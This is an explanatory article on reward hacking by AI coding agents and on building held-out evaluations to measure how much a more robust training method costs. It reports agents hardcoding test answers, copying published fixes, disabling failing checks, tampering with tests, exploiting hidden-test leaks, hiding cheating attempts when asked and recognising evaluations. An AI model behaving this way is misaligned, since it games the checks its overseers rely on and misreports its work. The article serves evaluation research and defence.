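# Accepting lower measured performance when an AI agent's reward function cannot be trusted

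## Measured performance, true performance and supervision quality

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use it to turn language models into agents, which carry out tasks through a long series of actions such as running commands, reading files and editing code. Designers can seldom express exactly what they want in a form that a computer can check many thousands of times, so they score something close to it. A capable agent may then find ways to raise its score that do not help the designer, or that do harm. Some training methods make this less likely, but the agents they produce usually score lower. It is hard to say whether that loss is worth accepting, because the designer already had reason to doubt that the score measured what they wanted.

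### A coding agent and its reward

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026), an investigation of coding models, describes how developers usually build tasks to train an agent to repair software faults. They search public code repositories for a reported fault that somebody has since repaired, copy the repository, and reset the copy to a point before the repair. The agent receives the old code and the report. After it stops, a script runs hidden tests on the result. These tests fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code, so a pass suggests that the agent has fixed the fault. Suppose a pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0.

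An episode is one attempt at a task from start to finish. The agent's policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. In a language model, a neural network computes those probabilities. Training runs the policy through many episodes and adjusts the network so that actions from well-rewarded episodes become more probable. In many tasks, rewards arrive at several points. The return is the sum of these rewards, though designers often count later ones somewhat less, and the value of a policy is its average return. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with all the reward that follows it, so if the agent is rewarded at the end for passing tests, even its first command becomes more probable, and it can learn long plans that nobody thought of.

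The agent's measured performance is its score on the reward it trains on, here the share of tasks whose tests pass. Its true performance is how well it does what the designer wants, here producing repairs that a maintainer of the software would be glad to accept. Designers cannot measure true performance directly, so they estimate it with the best evaluation they have.

Measured and true performance can differ even when the agent does not misbehave. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) sorts the errors of test-based rewards into false positives, where a wrong repair passes, and false negatives, where a right one fails. Its examples come from tasks that a program had generated from public code. Some task descriptions were only a few words long, or referred to private Slack discussions that the agent could not see. Some tests required the output to include a typo from the original repair.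 The program had checked that every test suite failed before the original repair and passed after it, but that check catches none of these problems.

Supervision quality is how closely the training signal follows true performance, including on behaviour the agent has not yet shown. A test suite that has judged every repair correctly so far may still misjudge the first repair of a new kind. The Qwen Team divide signal quality into faithfulness (how much of the user's intention the signal reflects), robustness (whether it stays faithful under pressure from an improving agent) and scalability (whether developers can produce it cheaply enough to train on). They argue that most existing signals have only two of these qualities. Unit tests are scalable and fairly robust but cover only a small part of what the user wants, a language model acting as judge is scalable and faithful but open to exploitation,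 and expert reviewers are faithful and robust but far too slow.

This sorting is rough, and it probably gives human reviewers too much credit once agents do things that reviewers cannot follow. The general point still has wide support. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey from Fudan University, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) treat rewards based on human preferences, on the verdicts of other AI models and on automatic checks all as proxies, or imperfect stand-ins for an objective that nobody can score directly.

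### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines reward hacking as getting a high reward in a way that the designer would not want if they understood it. The condition "if they understood it" means the definition includes cases that the designer never notices. The coding agent could hack its reward crudely by deleting the failing tests, writing code that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers, or making the program exit early with a success signal. A subtler method is to look up the answer. The tasks come from faults that somebody has already repaired, so the agent may be able to find the repair in the history of the copied repository or on the internet. If it pastes that repair in, it passes every test without having worked out the repair itself.

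Developers see this in their own training runs. Xiaomi's report on its *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) models describes a tendency toward reward hacking in early experiments, where published fixes repeatedly leaked into repair tasks. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team reviewed one of its models' attempts at training tasks, after removing later changes from the repository histories and cutting network access where a task did not need it. The model passed the tests in 59.99% of attempts overall. The pass rate was 72.34% in the 4.32% of attempts where it retrieved some artefact of the existing solution, and 47.29% in attempts that involved tampering with the tests.

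So in that environment, looking up the answer correlated with success and tampering did not, so training on the test result would tend to reinforce looking up answers. The correlation is weak (0.054) and need not be causal, since published solutions may be easier to find for easier tasks.

Such cases are examples of Goodhart's law, usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) traces the law to a 1975 paper by the economist Charles Goodhart on British monetary policy. Early in reinforcement learning, as Wang and colleagues describe it, a higher reward goes together with better work. Further optimisation moves the policy toward unusual outputs that hardly occurred in the data used to build the evaluator, and for these outputs a higher reward no longer goes together with better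 work. This can happen without the agent intending to cheat, because training reinforces whatever scores well, whether it is a hack or an honest solution.

People sometimes call reward hacking "overfitting", but Farquhar and colleagues distinguish the two. Overfitting is a failure to generalise. An overfitted coding agent passes the tests on the repositories it trained on but fails on new ones. Reward hacking comes from a badly specified reward and can occur even when the agent generalises perfectly. An agent that has learned to retrieve the existing fix may do so just as skilfully in a repository it has never seen.

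The standard guard against overfitting is to set some tasks aside and check that the score holds up on them. This check cannot detect a reward hack that generalises if the same kind of test scores the new tasks, because the hack will inflate those scores just as much. More training data of the same kind will not help either, so the designer needs a different measurement.

### Can the designer simply fix the reward?

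The obvious response to a hack is to repair the reward function so that it no longer rewards the hack. Developers frequently do this, and it often works. But someone has to notice the hack first, and the repaired function may still be exploitable in other ways. Skalse and colleagues asked what properties a reward function would need to be impossible to hack.

Their definition compares policies in pairs. Write J for the value of a policy. A proxy reward and the true reward are hackable if there are two policies π and π′, among those the agent could adopt, such that

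J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

A proxy reward is hackable if some change of policy raises measured performance but lowers true performance. If no pair of policies allows this, the proxy is unhackable, and raising measured performance never lowers true performance.

Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each room at 1. If the proxy reward pays for the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, it can do no harm, because it doesn't reverse the order of any two of the eight possible plans. If it pays only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone beats cleaning the other two rooms by 1 to 0 on the proxy but loses by 1 to 2 on the true reward. Small changes in the true values can also make a proxy hackable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that pays 1 for every room is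 unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because cleaning the kitchen alone is then worth more than cleaning the attic and bedroom together.

These cases are safe only because the robot has just eight plans. If it can choose its actions probabilistically, as language models do, the first proxy also fails. A policy that cleans only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and has a true value of 1. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time scores only 0.5 on the proxy but has a true value of 1.5.

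Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. Over the set of all policies, including those that act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is trivial, meaning that it gives all policies the same value. Their abstract mentions only the trivial case, but the theorem also allows complete agreement. The result holds because a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. One can picture each policy as a point whose coordinates are those frequencies, and each reward as a direction in that space. If the two directions differ and the available policies fill a region with some volume, then from any point inside the region, some small step raises the value under one reward and lowers it under the other. Considering only policies that already score well on the proxy, or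 only nearly deterministic ones, does not help, since both sets still have volume.

Finite sets of policies are the exception, because a useful unhackable proxy always exists for them provided the points do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds this minor condition to the original statement and recovers the main impossibility result as a special case of a broader theory.

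The theorem does not apply directly to coding agents built on language models, because it covers finite environments and a neural network of fixed size cannot represent every policy. For infinite sets of policies without volume, Skalse and colleagues give one example that admits an unhackable proxy and one that does not. They also concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a reversal even if training would never come near the policies involved, and it treats a strange policy with low reward and excellent true results the same as a dangerous one with high reward and poor true results.

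A hackable reward function does not always lead to hacking. In experiments by Pan and others, optimising deliberately imperfect rewards led to hacking in five of nine settings. Laidlaw and colleagues, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), later proposed a definition closer to what practitioners fear. Under it, hacking has occurred when the policy optimised for the proxy does worse on the true reward than a comparison policy, such as typical human driving for a self-driving car.

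Even so, the result means that a designer cannot make a reward safe to optimise without limit unless it ranks all policies correctly. Repairs to the reward still improve supervision quality and are worth making, but they do not guarantee that unlimited optimisation is safe. Skalse and colleagues see three remaining options: limit the policies the agent can adopt, limit or otherwise control the optimisation, or do something other than optimise a reward. The first two mean deliberately giving up some reward.

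### What a more robust method gives up

Farquhar and colleagues ask whether designers should "knowingly accept a possible reduction in observed performance to improve potentially unobservable properties". Observed performance here means measured performance, and the unobservable property is whether the agent earns its reward in a way the designer would approve of, in cases too intricate for the designer to tell. They picture a spotlight on the strategies that human experts understand. One approach is to try to widen the beam, so that people can judge more of what the agent does. Their own method keeps the agent inside the beam by rewarding each step for how useful an overseer expects it to be, regardless of later results.

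An agent that keeps to familiar strategies can miss better ones, and the best-known example comes from the board game Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo won four of five games against Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles. Its 37th move in the second game was so unconventional that professional commentators thought it was a mistake, and Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win. AlphaGo had started from records of human games and then played against itself a great many times, with training reinforcing the strategies that won, and this took it well beyond familiar human play.

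People could trust the training that produced AlphaGo's move 37 without understanding the move, because the reward in Go is perfectly specified. The designers rewarded winning, which is exactly what they wanted. A strategy that nobody understands is harder to judge when the reward may be flawed. Suppose the coding agent restructures half a program in a way that no reviewer can follow, and all the tests pass. It may have found a better design than any human would have, or it may have found a weakness in the tests. A reviewer has much the same evidence in both cases, a high score and a strategy that looks odd. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that people can in general tell which case they are in, or even notice that the question arises.

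A method that keeps the agent to strategies its overseers understand prevents it from learning incomprehensible plans, whether those plans exploit the tests or are brilliant. The researchers who proposed the method say that AlphaGo's Move 37 would be difficult and perhaps impossible to reach with it. They describe a trade-off between the capacity for novel excellence and the strength of the evidence that the agent's actions are beneficial. The right balance depends on how bad the bad strategies could be, how good the good ones could be, and how likely training is to find each, none of which can be determined from the reward.

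Compared with ordinary training, a robust method can change an agent's measured performance, which is its score on the reward, and its true performance by different amounts. In Go the two are the same, so a method that rules out move 37 makes a weaker player. For the coding agent, one can fall while the other rises. If ordinary training mostly taught the agent to find existing repairs, a method that prevents this will lower the pass rate but may well make the agent better at repairing software. If ordinary training taught the agent to produce sound but unfamiliar repairs, a method that prevents this will lower both the pass rate and true performance.

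The fall in the pass rate looks the same in both situations, so it cannot distinguish them by itself. Nor is it evidence that the method works, since a bug in the training code would also lower the score. In *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, a post that accompanies the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say that their agents will often look worse than ordinary ones "almost by definition", because people look at the reward and the method does not maximise the total reward. They intend the method for designers who do not believe that maximising their reward would give them the best agent. They add that such a designer may be able to see the difference with a high-quality evaluation that was not used in training.

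## Building a held-out evaluation of true performance

A held-out evaluation is a test of true performance that the designer never uses for training or for choosing between models. Training may need verdicts on hundreds of thousands of attempts, but an evaluation can work with a few hundred or a few thousand, so the designer can use a judge that would be much too slow or expensive for training. To build one, the designer writes down what the agent should do, chooses a better judge than training uses, keeps that judge out of training and model selection, and then tries to fool it.

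### Writing down the intent

In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), searched the logs of its own agent evaluations for cheating. CAISI counts a solution as cheating when it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the agent broke a stated rule or understood that it was doing anything wrong. Evaluators can apply that definition only if they know exactly what they intended, and CAISI found that its own instructions had often left this unclear.

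CVE-Bench is a set of hacking exercises in which the agent is meant to attack a server through one particular known vulnerability. CAISI's original instructions did not state this requirement. GPT-4o flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding, and the grader accepted this. The instructions also forbade looking up more information about the vulnerability, although CAISI thought it reasonable to download the source code, as human researchers often do. The new rules require the agent to use the named vulnerability and allow it to inspect the source code. CAISI now advises evaluators to state "all and only the rules that evaluators intend to enforce".

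Held-out tests must check only what the task description requires. They may use new inputs, combine several requirements, or check a requirement that the visible tests skip, but they may not require a function name, output order or rounding convention that the description leaves open. The tests in the Qwen Team's example, which required a typo from the original repair, break this rule. An honest agent fails such a test, and the designer then mistakes the failure for a gap between measured and true performance.

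Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) show how much this matters with *EvilGenie*, a benchmark for reward hacking in programming. They ran three commercial coding agents on 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, and sorted the results by hand and with automatic checks. In nine of the problems, which they call ambiguous, the tests accept only one of several valid answers or contradict the problem statement. A heuristic solution here works for many inputs without solving the general problem.

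| Share of solutions | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct, 145 clear problems | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Honest and correct, 9 ambiguous problems | 22.2% | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| Hardcoded test answers, clear | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Hardcoded test answers, ambiguous | 44.4% | 33.3% | 22.2% |
| Heuristic solution, clear | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
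| Heuristic solution, ambiguous | 11.1% | 22.2% | 0% |

There are only nine ambiguous problems, so one solution changes a rate by 11 percentage points. The difference between ambiguous and clear problems is still hard to attribute to chance, since the agents hardcoded answers in 9 of 27 attempts at ambiguous problems and in 4 of 435 attempts at clear ones. Some of the ambiguous problems are almost impossible to pass without hardcoding, so the high rate on ambiguous problems reflects the tests at least as much as the agents.

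### Choosing a more expensive judge

Hidden tests are the easiest way to improve on a reward that uses visible ones. In *EvilGenie*, each agent had ten minutes in a folder that held the problem, a template for the solution, the visible tests and the script that runs them. The agent could edit all four files, so hacking was easy. Gabor and colleagues held out a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and ran them after the agent finished.

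On the clear problems, nine submissions passed the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Five were hacks or heuristic solutions. A typical heuristic solves small inputs by brute force and returns a fixed answer, such as 0, for large ones. The other four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an edge case, and each failed just one hidden test. Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed every test, including the hidden ones, because the tests covered the possible inputs poorly, and hidden tests drawn at random from a suite have the same gaps in coverage as the rest of the suite. On the ambiguous problems, one outright hack from each agent also passed the hidden tests.

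To find out what a flawed signal does over a whole training run, researchers need a task where they can compute true performance exactly. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) builds one from an arithmetic game. The agent receives some numbers and a target, and must write an expression that uses each number once and equals the target. The problem and the checking code are in separate files, and the agent can rewrite both. The reward is 1 if the checking code, as the agent leaves it, reports success. True performance is 1 if the expression solves the original problem. Khalifa and colleagues kept true performance out of training, and they call an attempt a hack if its reward is 1 but its true performance is 0.

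Of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to hack. The next step was to fine-tune models on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, o4-mini, keeping every solution that passed the tests. About 1.2% of these were hacks. After this fine-tuning, reinforcement learning raised the hack rate of one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, above 96%, and its reward climbed while its true performance collapsed.

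The exact score also showed that some remedies were bad, though a designer who tracked only the hack rate would have called all three successful. Two versions of an instruction not to touch the tests cut this model's hacking to below 20%, but the stricter wording drove true performance to zero and the milder one left it near 40%. Removing the hacked examples before fine-tuning kept hacking near zero, and true performance reached about 78%.

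Most tasks have no such exact score. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, Khalifa and colleagues showed the models up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. They warn that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones does not prove hacking, since ordinary bugs produce the same pattern, as they did in *EvilGenie*. So they had a language model check each solution for values copied from the visible tests or answers hardcoded to pass them. Its labels agreed moderately to substantially with human labels (Cohen's kappa of 0.60 to 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). By this measure, the share of hacks among solutions that passed the visible tests rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the arithmetic game.

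The warning matters less for estimating true performance, because a solution that fails a fair hidden test is bad whether the agent cheated or made a mistake. Hidden tests can therefore reveal a gap between measured and true performance without identifying any hacks. The designer has to read solutions to explain the gap, or to find bad ones that pass.

Language models can do much of that reading. On the clear problems in *EvilGenie*, GPT-5 as judge caught every hack that human reviewers had confirmed and raised one false alarm. That result rests on only 12 cases, though, and Gabor and colleagues note that others have had less success with model judges, probably because hacks are harder to spot in large programs. If the training reward already comes from a language model, the held-out judge should come from a different model family, because a related judge may share the weaknesses that the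 agent has learned to exploit. A panel of models from several families is safer still. CAISI combines the scores of several reviewer models to reduce the effect of one reviewer's occasional mistakes, and found that reviewers were much more reliable when they could see the intended solution.

Human experts are still the best judges of questions such as whether a maintainer would accept a repair. Their time is best spent on cases where the panel of models disagrees, plus a random sample of cases where it agrees, which is needed to find errors that all the models share.

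### Why a random split is too weak

Developers usually hold out tasks by splitting a benchmark at random and training on one part. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, measured how much such a split can reveal. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training questions and another, the oracle, directly on its test questions. They then scored both on the test questions and computed the Oracle Performance Gap:

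OPG = (oracle's score − ordinary model's score) / oracle's score.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 68.80% before reinforcement learning, 74.04% after it was trained on the training questions and 74.00% after it was trained on the test questions. Training on the test questions therefore gave it no advantage. Under supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, the score on the same benchmark was much higher after training on the test questions (64.20%) than after training on the training questions (23.60%).

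Chen and colleagues conclude that these test sets can no longer be used to distinguish between models. A gap near zero could also mean that reinforcement learning teaches skills that carry over perfectly to new questions of the same kind. Either way, the split provides little evidence about performance on questions of a different kind. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 closely related problems and tested it on five groups of new ones. It scored 7.25 points higher than the untrained model on the group most similar to the training problems and 2.5 points lower on the least similar. Each group had only 80 problems, so the 2.5-point loss amounts to two problems, but the gain shrank with each less similar group. In another test, they replaced a mathematical rule in each problem with an invented one, and a trained model's score fell from 74.80% to 41.20%. This test compared one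 model's scores on two sets of problems, so it does not establish that reinforcement learning caused the weakness.

Most of their tasks were mathematical, and they say it is unclear whether the pattern extends to writing code. Even if it does not, a random split normally keeps the training grader, so it misses any hack that generalises. A better evaluation holds out whole repositories and types of fault, includes tasks harder than those in training, and uses a judge that training never used. Results should also be reported separately for each difficulty level, because Chen and colleagues found that models trained on different levels had nearly the same average score but differed widely on the hardest problems.

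### Keeping the evaluation out of training and selection

A held-out evaluation loses some of its independence each time the designer uses its results to decide what to try next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this with pure noise in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random variables and a random label, so no classifier could truly beat 50%. A simulated analyst kept the variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was large enough in both. She then combined the 500 with the strongest training correlations into a classifier. It scored over 63% on both the training and held-out data, even though she had used the held-out set only to check which variables to keep.

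Choosing the best of several models has the same effect on a smaller scale. Suppose a designer saves 20 checkpoints, which are copies of the agent from different points in training, and all of them have a true performance of 60%. The designer measures each with a standard error of 2 points, roughly what 600 pass-or-fail tasks would give. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the highest of 20 lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value:

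expected score of the winner ≈ 60 + 1.87 × 2 ≈ 63.7.

The highest-scoring of the 20 checkpoints looks 3.7 points better than it is. This inflation would be about 2.3 points with five checkpoints and 5.0 with a hundred. It is smaller if all the checkpoints attempt the same tasks, because an easy set of tasks then raises all their scores equally. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the inflation with 20 checkpoints is about 2.6 points.

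This can decide a comparison between training methods. If the designer compares the best of 20 checkpoints from ordinary training with a single checkpoint from a more robust method, the selection alone can give ordinary training an advantage of up to 3.7 points. Chen and colleagues made a similar mistake in one experiment, where they chose each model's checkpoint by its accuracy on a balanced test set and then compared the models' accuracy on that same set.

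The simple remedy for selection bias is to choose the checkpoint on one set of tasks and then measure it once on another. Repeated selection creates a further problem when the agent may be hacking its reward. If a designer tries many training recipes and keeps the one that scores best on the held-out evaluation, this favours agents that fool the held-out judge as well as agents that do good work. The search applies far less pressure than training does, but it still optimises against a proxy.

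Dwork and colleagues offer a more elaborate remedy called Thresholdout, a program that controls the analyst's access to the held-out data. When the analyst submits a model, the program compares its training and held-out scores. If the two are close, the program returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that they agree. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the held-out score with some noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. In the experiment with random data, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% score.

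Thresholdout suits large data sets better than agent evaluations. For 20 queries answered to within 5 points with 95% confidence, the main term in the required sample size is about 2,400 tasks, and constant factors raise it further. Thresholdout also uses up some of its budget each time measured and true performance differ, which a designer with a hackable reward expects to happen for many agents. For most teams, a sealed set of tasks that they open once and then replace is more practical.

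### Trying to break it

Before relying on the evaluation, the designer should try to make it fail. The designer can submit solutions known to be bad, such as a repair that hardcodes the visible answers, and check that the judge rejects them. The designer can also submit unusual but correct solutions and check that the judge accepts them. A strong agent can then look for ways to score highly without doing the task. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers have already shown that hacking alone can get near-perfect scores on some of the main benchmarks.

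Agents also cheat on evaluations without being told to, so the designer should review what they did as well as their scores. CAISI used language models to search its logs and had people confirm each successful case. On Cybench, a set of 40 security challenges in which the agent must find a secret string, GPT-5 solved three by finding published answers online, and o3 solved one the same way. On 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix real software bugs, o3 twice copied from a newer version of the code. o4-mini passed five tasks with fixes that would clearly not work in practice, including one where it disabled the failing check.

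Successful cheating was rare on most of the benchmarks, though CAISI says its search may have missed cases. Failed attempts were much more common. Every model tested on Cybench tried to guess the secret string, and several models edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, which gained them nothing because the benchmark restores the tests before grading. Five tasks in 498 account for about one percentage point of a score. That hardly matters when judging a single model, but it matters when two training methods differ by two or three points and one of them produces more cheating.

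CAISI responded by running its coding evaluations offline and limiting internet access in its security evaluations. It also recommends removing repository histories that contain the answer and failing any attempt that breaks the stated rules. Asking the agent whether it cheated is a poor substitute for reading the logs. All five models that the UK's AI Security Institute tested on security tasks tried to get around the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The institute also found that models did not reliably report these attempts when asked, as quoted in Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Frontier Model Evaluations Show They Cheat* (2026).

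Reviewers who search logs for hacks can never be sure they found them all. Roth and colleagues avoid this problem by planting the exploits themselves. They put text games inside a simulated file system and hid opportunities to cheat: a file containing the solution, a bug in the game's source code, and, in two-player games, files that let the agent read or alter its opponent's instructions. A program records when the agent uses one of these exploits, so nobody has to judge whether a hack occurred.

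Across 12 models and 21 games, agents used a planted exploit in 17.2% of runs on average, where a run is three games in a row. Rates ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast, and a model's rate for one exploit did not predict its rate for another. For example, GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of runs but opened the hidden solution in only 10%. In separate experiments with five of the models, hacking generally increased as the games became harder, so an evaluation of easy tasks will tend to understate it. Explicitly forbidding hacks reduced their rate but did not eliminate them.

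Planted exploits measure how readily an agent takes known kinds of shortcuts, but an agent that ignores them may still find one that nobody planted. They are also an uncertain guide to true performance. Roth and colleagues report how often each model wins the games in which it did not hack, but if models hack mostly when they are about to lose, the remaining games are the easier ones and the win rate overstates true performance.

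### Agents that recognise a test

Even a sealed evaluation with an excellent judge measures only how the agent behaves during the evaluation. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from an evaluation or from real use, using 413 evaluation transcripts and 333 from real use. It scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and the newest closed model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

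These figures measure whether models can recognise a test when asked. The evidence is mixed on whether they do so unprompted and act on it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) recounts that Anthropic altered the internal activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its awareness of being tested, and that in some cases the model then became more likely to misbehave. In the paper's own experiments on reward hacking, models very rarely mentioned being tested, though they may have noticed without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews studies in which the size and even the direction of the effect of test awareness varied between models, and one in which adding or removing remarks about being tested hardly changed the answers of open-weight models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift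 in Language Models* (2026) reports that at least one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

If an agent behaves better when it recognises a test, the evaluation will understate the gap. A comparison between two training methods can still be valid if both agents react to the same degree, but the designer cannot assume this, because training can change how much a model thinks about being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the rate at which Sonnet 4.5 voiced awareness of being tested rose from 20% to 80% over its training.

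Designers can make an evaluation harder to recognise as a test by building its tasks from real work. They can also check how easily models distinguish it from ordinary use, which *EvalDetectBench* allows for each benchmark separately. Those with access to a model's internals can repeat the evaluation while suppressing the model's awareness of being tested, as Anthropic did, and see whether the results change. The most direct check is to have the same judges grade a sample of the agent's actual work after release, when there is no test for it to recognise.

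## Measuring what a more robust method costs

To find out how much performance a robust method gives up, a designer with a held-out evaluation can train one agent with ordinary reinforcement learning and another with the robust method. Both should start from the same model and train on the same tasks with the same amount of computing. They then attempt the same held-out tasks, and two graders score every attempt. The ordinary training grader gives measured performance for both agents, even if the robust method trains on a different reward, and the held-out judge gives true performance.

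The training grader has to score the held-out tasks too. If measured performance came from the training tasks, the gap would include overfitting as well as reward hacking.

The measured cost is the ordinary agent's measured performance minus the robust agent's. The true cost is the same subtraction for true performance, and it is negative when the robust agent does better work. Here are invented scores for ordinary training and for two robust methods, A and B:

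| | Measured | True | Gap | Measured cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 95 | 60 | 35 | | |
| Method A | 80 | 72 | 8 | 15 | −12 |
| Method B | 80 | 55 | 25 | 15 | 5 |

Method A lowers reward by 15 points but improves performance on the designer's intended task by 12, so it produces a better agent than ordinary training. Method B makes the agent 5 points worse at the intended task. The designer can weigh this known loss against the hacks Method B prevents, and it may still be worth using if they would do serious harm.

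On the reward, both comparisons read 95 against 80. The missing information is how much the gap changes:

true cost = measured cost − (gap under ordinary RL − gap under the robust method).

Method A narrows the gap by 27 points and method B by 10, but neither number can be calculated from the reward alone. A robust method improves true performance only when it narrows the gap by more than it lowers the reward. A small gap is therefore worth little by itself. Method B has a smaller gap than ordinary training but worse true performance, and an agent that fails every task has no gap.

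This comparison can be unfair if the ordinary agent did better work earlier in training, before it learned to hack. A designer who could have stopped training at that point should compare the robust method with that earlier checkpoint. The comparison can also be unfair if the designer trains each method only once, because training runs vary by chance and a difference between the two agents may come from the particular runs. Adding more test tasks will not reveal this.

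### Separating hacks from honest mistakes

The gap between two graders' pass rates on the same attempts is the share of attempts that pass the training grader but are bad, minus the share that fail it but are good. The gap can therefore be near zero even when the training grader makes many errors in both directions. The bad attempts that pass also include both hacks and honest mistakes.

Suppose for simplicity that no good attempt fails. Method B's scores of 80 and 55 could then arise in very different ways:

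| Per 100 attempts | Ordinary RL | Method A | Method B, few hacks | Method B, many hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good work that passes | 60 | 72 | 55 | 55 |
| Hacks that pass | 28 | 2 | 2 | 22 |
| Honest mistakes that pass | 7 | 6 | 23 | 3 |
| Attempts that fail | 5 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

If method B leaves 2 hacks, it has worked as intended, and the remaining problem is that the agent isn't good enough at repairing software. More training or better tests might fix that. If method B leaves 22 hacks, it has barely reduced hacking and has also lost 5 points of good work, so there is little reason to use it.

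Reviewers and model judges can sort the bad passes by reading them. The designer can also close the shortcut, for example by cutting network access or restoring the original tests before grading, and run the same tasks again. If the agent now repairs the fault honestly, it was able to do the work and took the shortcut anyway. If it fails, it was probably using the shortcut to cover a lack of ability, and closing the shortcut will lower its reward without making it better at the task. The starting model, which has not yet trained on this reward, is a useful baseline because its bad passes mostly show how often the tests let ordinary mistakes through.

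The designer also has to decide how to score a hack. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, faced this decision in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time, which is called the model's 50% time horizon. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. On one task it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and on another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

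| How METR scored cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The estimate changes by a factor of more than 20 even though the model's behavior is the same. Time horizons are unusually sensitive because they depend on a few very long tasks. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, and leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

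A simple pass rate changes less, but the rule for scoring hacks can still reverse a comparison. In the invented example, counting hacks as failures gives ordinary training 60 passes and method A 72. Counting them as successes gives 88 and 74. Leaving them out gives 60 of 72 attempts and 72 of 98, or 83% and 73%, so the agent that hacks more looks better because its hacked tasks are excluded from the total. A hack is a failure by the definition of true performance used here, so the designer should count it as one. It is best to choose this rule before seeing any results, and to publish the number of hacks so that others can apply a different rule.

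### How many tasks the comparison needs

Both agents attempt the same tasks, so the designer should analyse the differences task by task. With pass-or-fail scores, the difference on a task is 1 if only the ordinary agent succeeds, −1 if only the robust agent succeeds, and 0 otherwise. Let d be the share of tasks on which the agents differ and Δ the average difference, which is the true cost as a fraction. The variance of the differences is then d − Δ². Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula for sample size, which in this case becomes

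n = 7.84 (d − Δ²) / Δ².

The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the agents are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of Δ. If the agents differ on 20% of tasks, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 620 tasks, and detecting a 2-point difference takes about 3,900. Detecting Method A's 12-point difference would take only about 100.

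Pairing reduces the number of tasks needed because the two agents tend to succeed and fail on the same ones. If they attempted separate sets of tasks, distinguishing scores of 60 and 55 would take about 1,530 tasks per agent. Pairing helps less if the robust method changes the agent's behaviour a great deal. If the agents' results differ on 40% of tasks (d = 0.4), detecting the same 5-point difference would take about 1,250 shared tasks. The designer can estimate d from a small pilot.

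Running each agent several times on every task also makes smaller differences detectable. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. More answers to the same questions cannot remove the remaining noise, which comes from the choice of questions.

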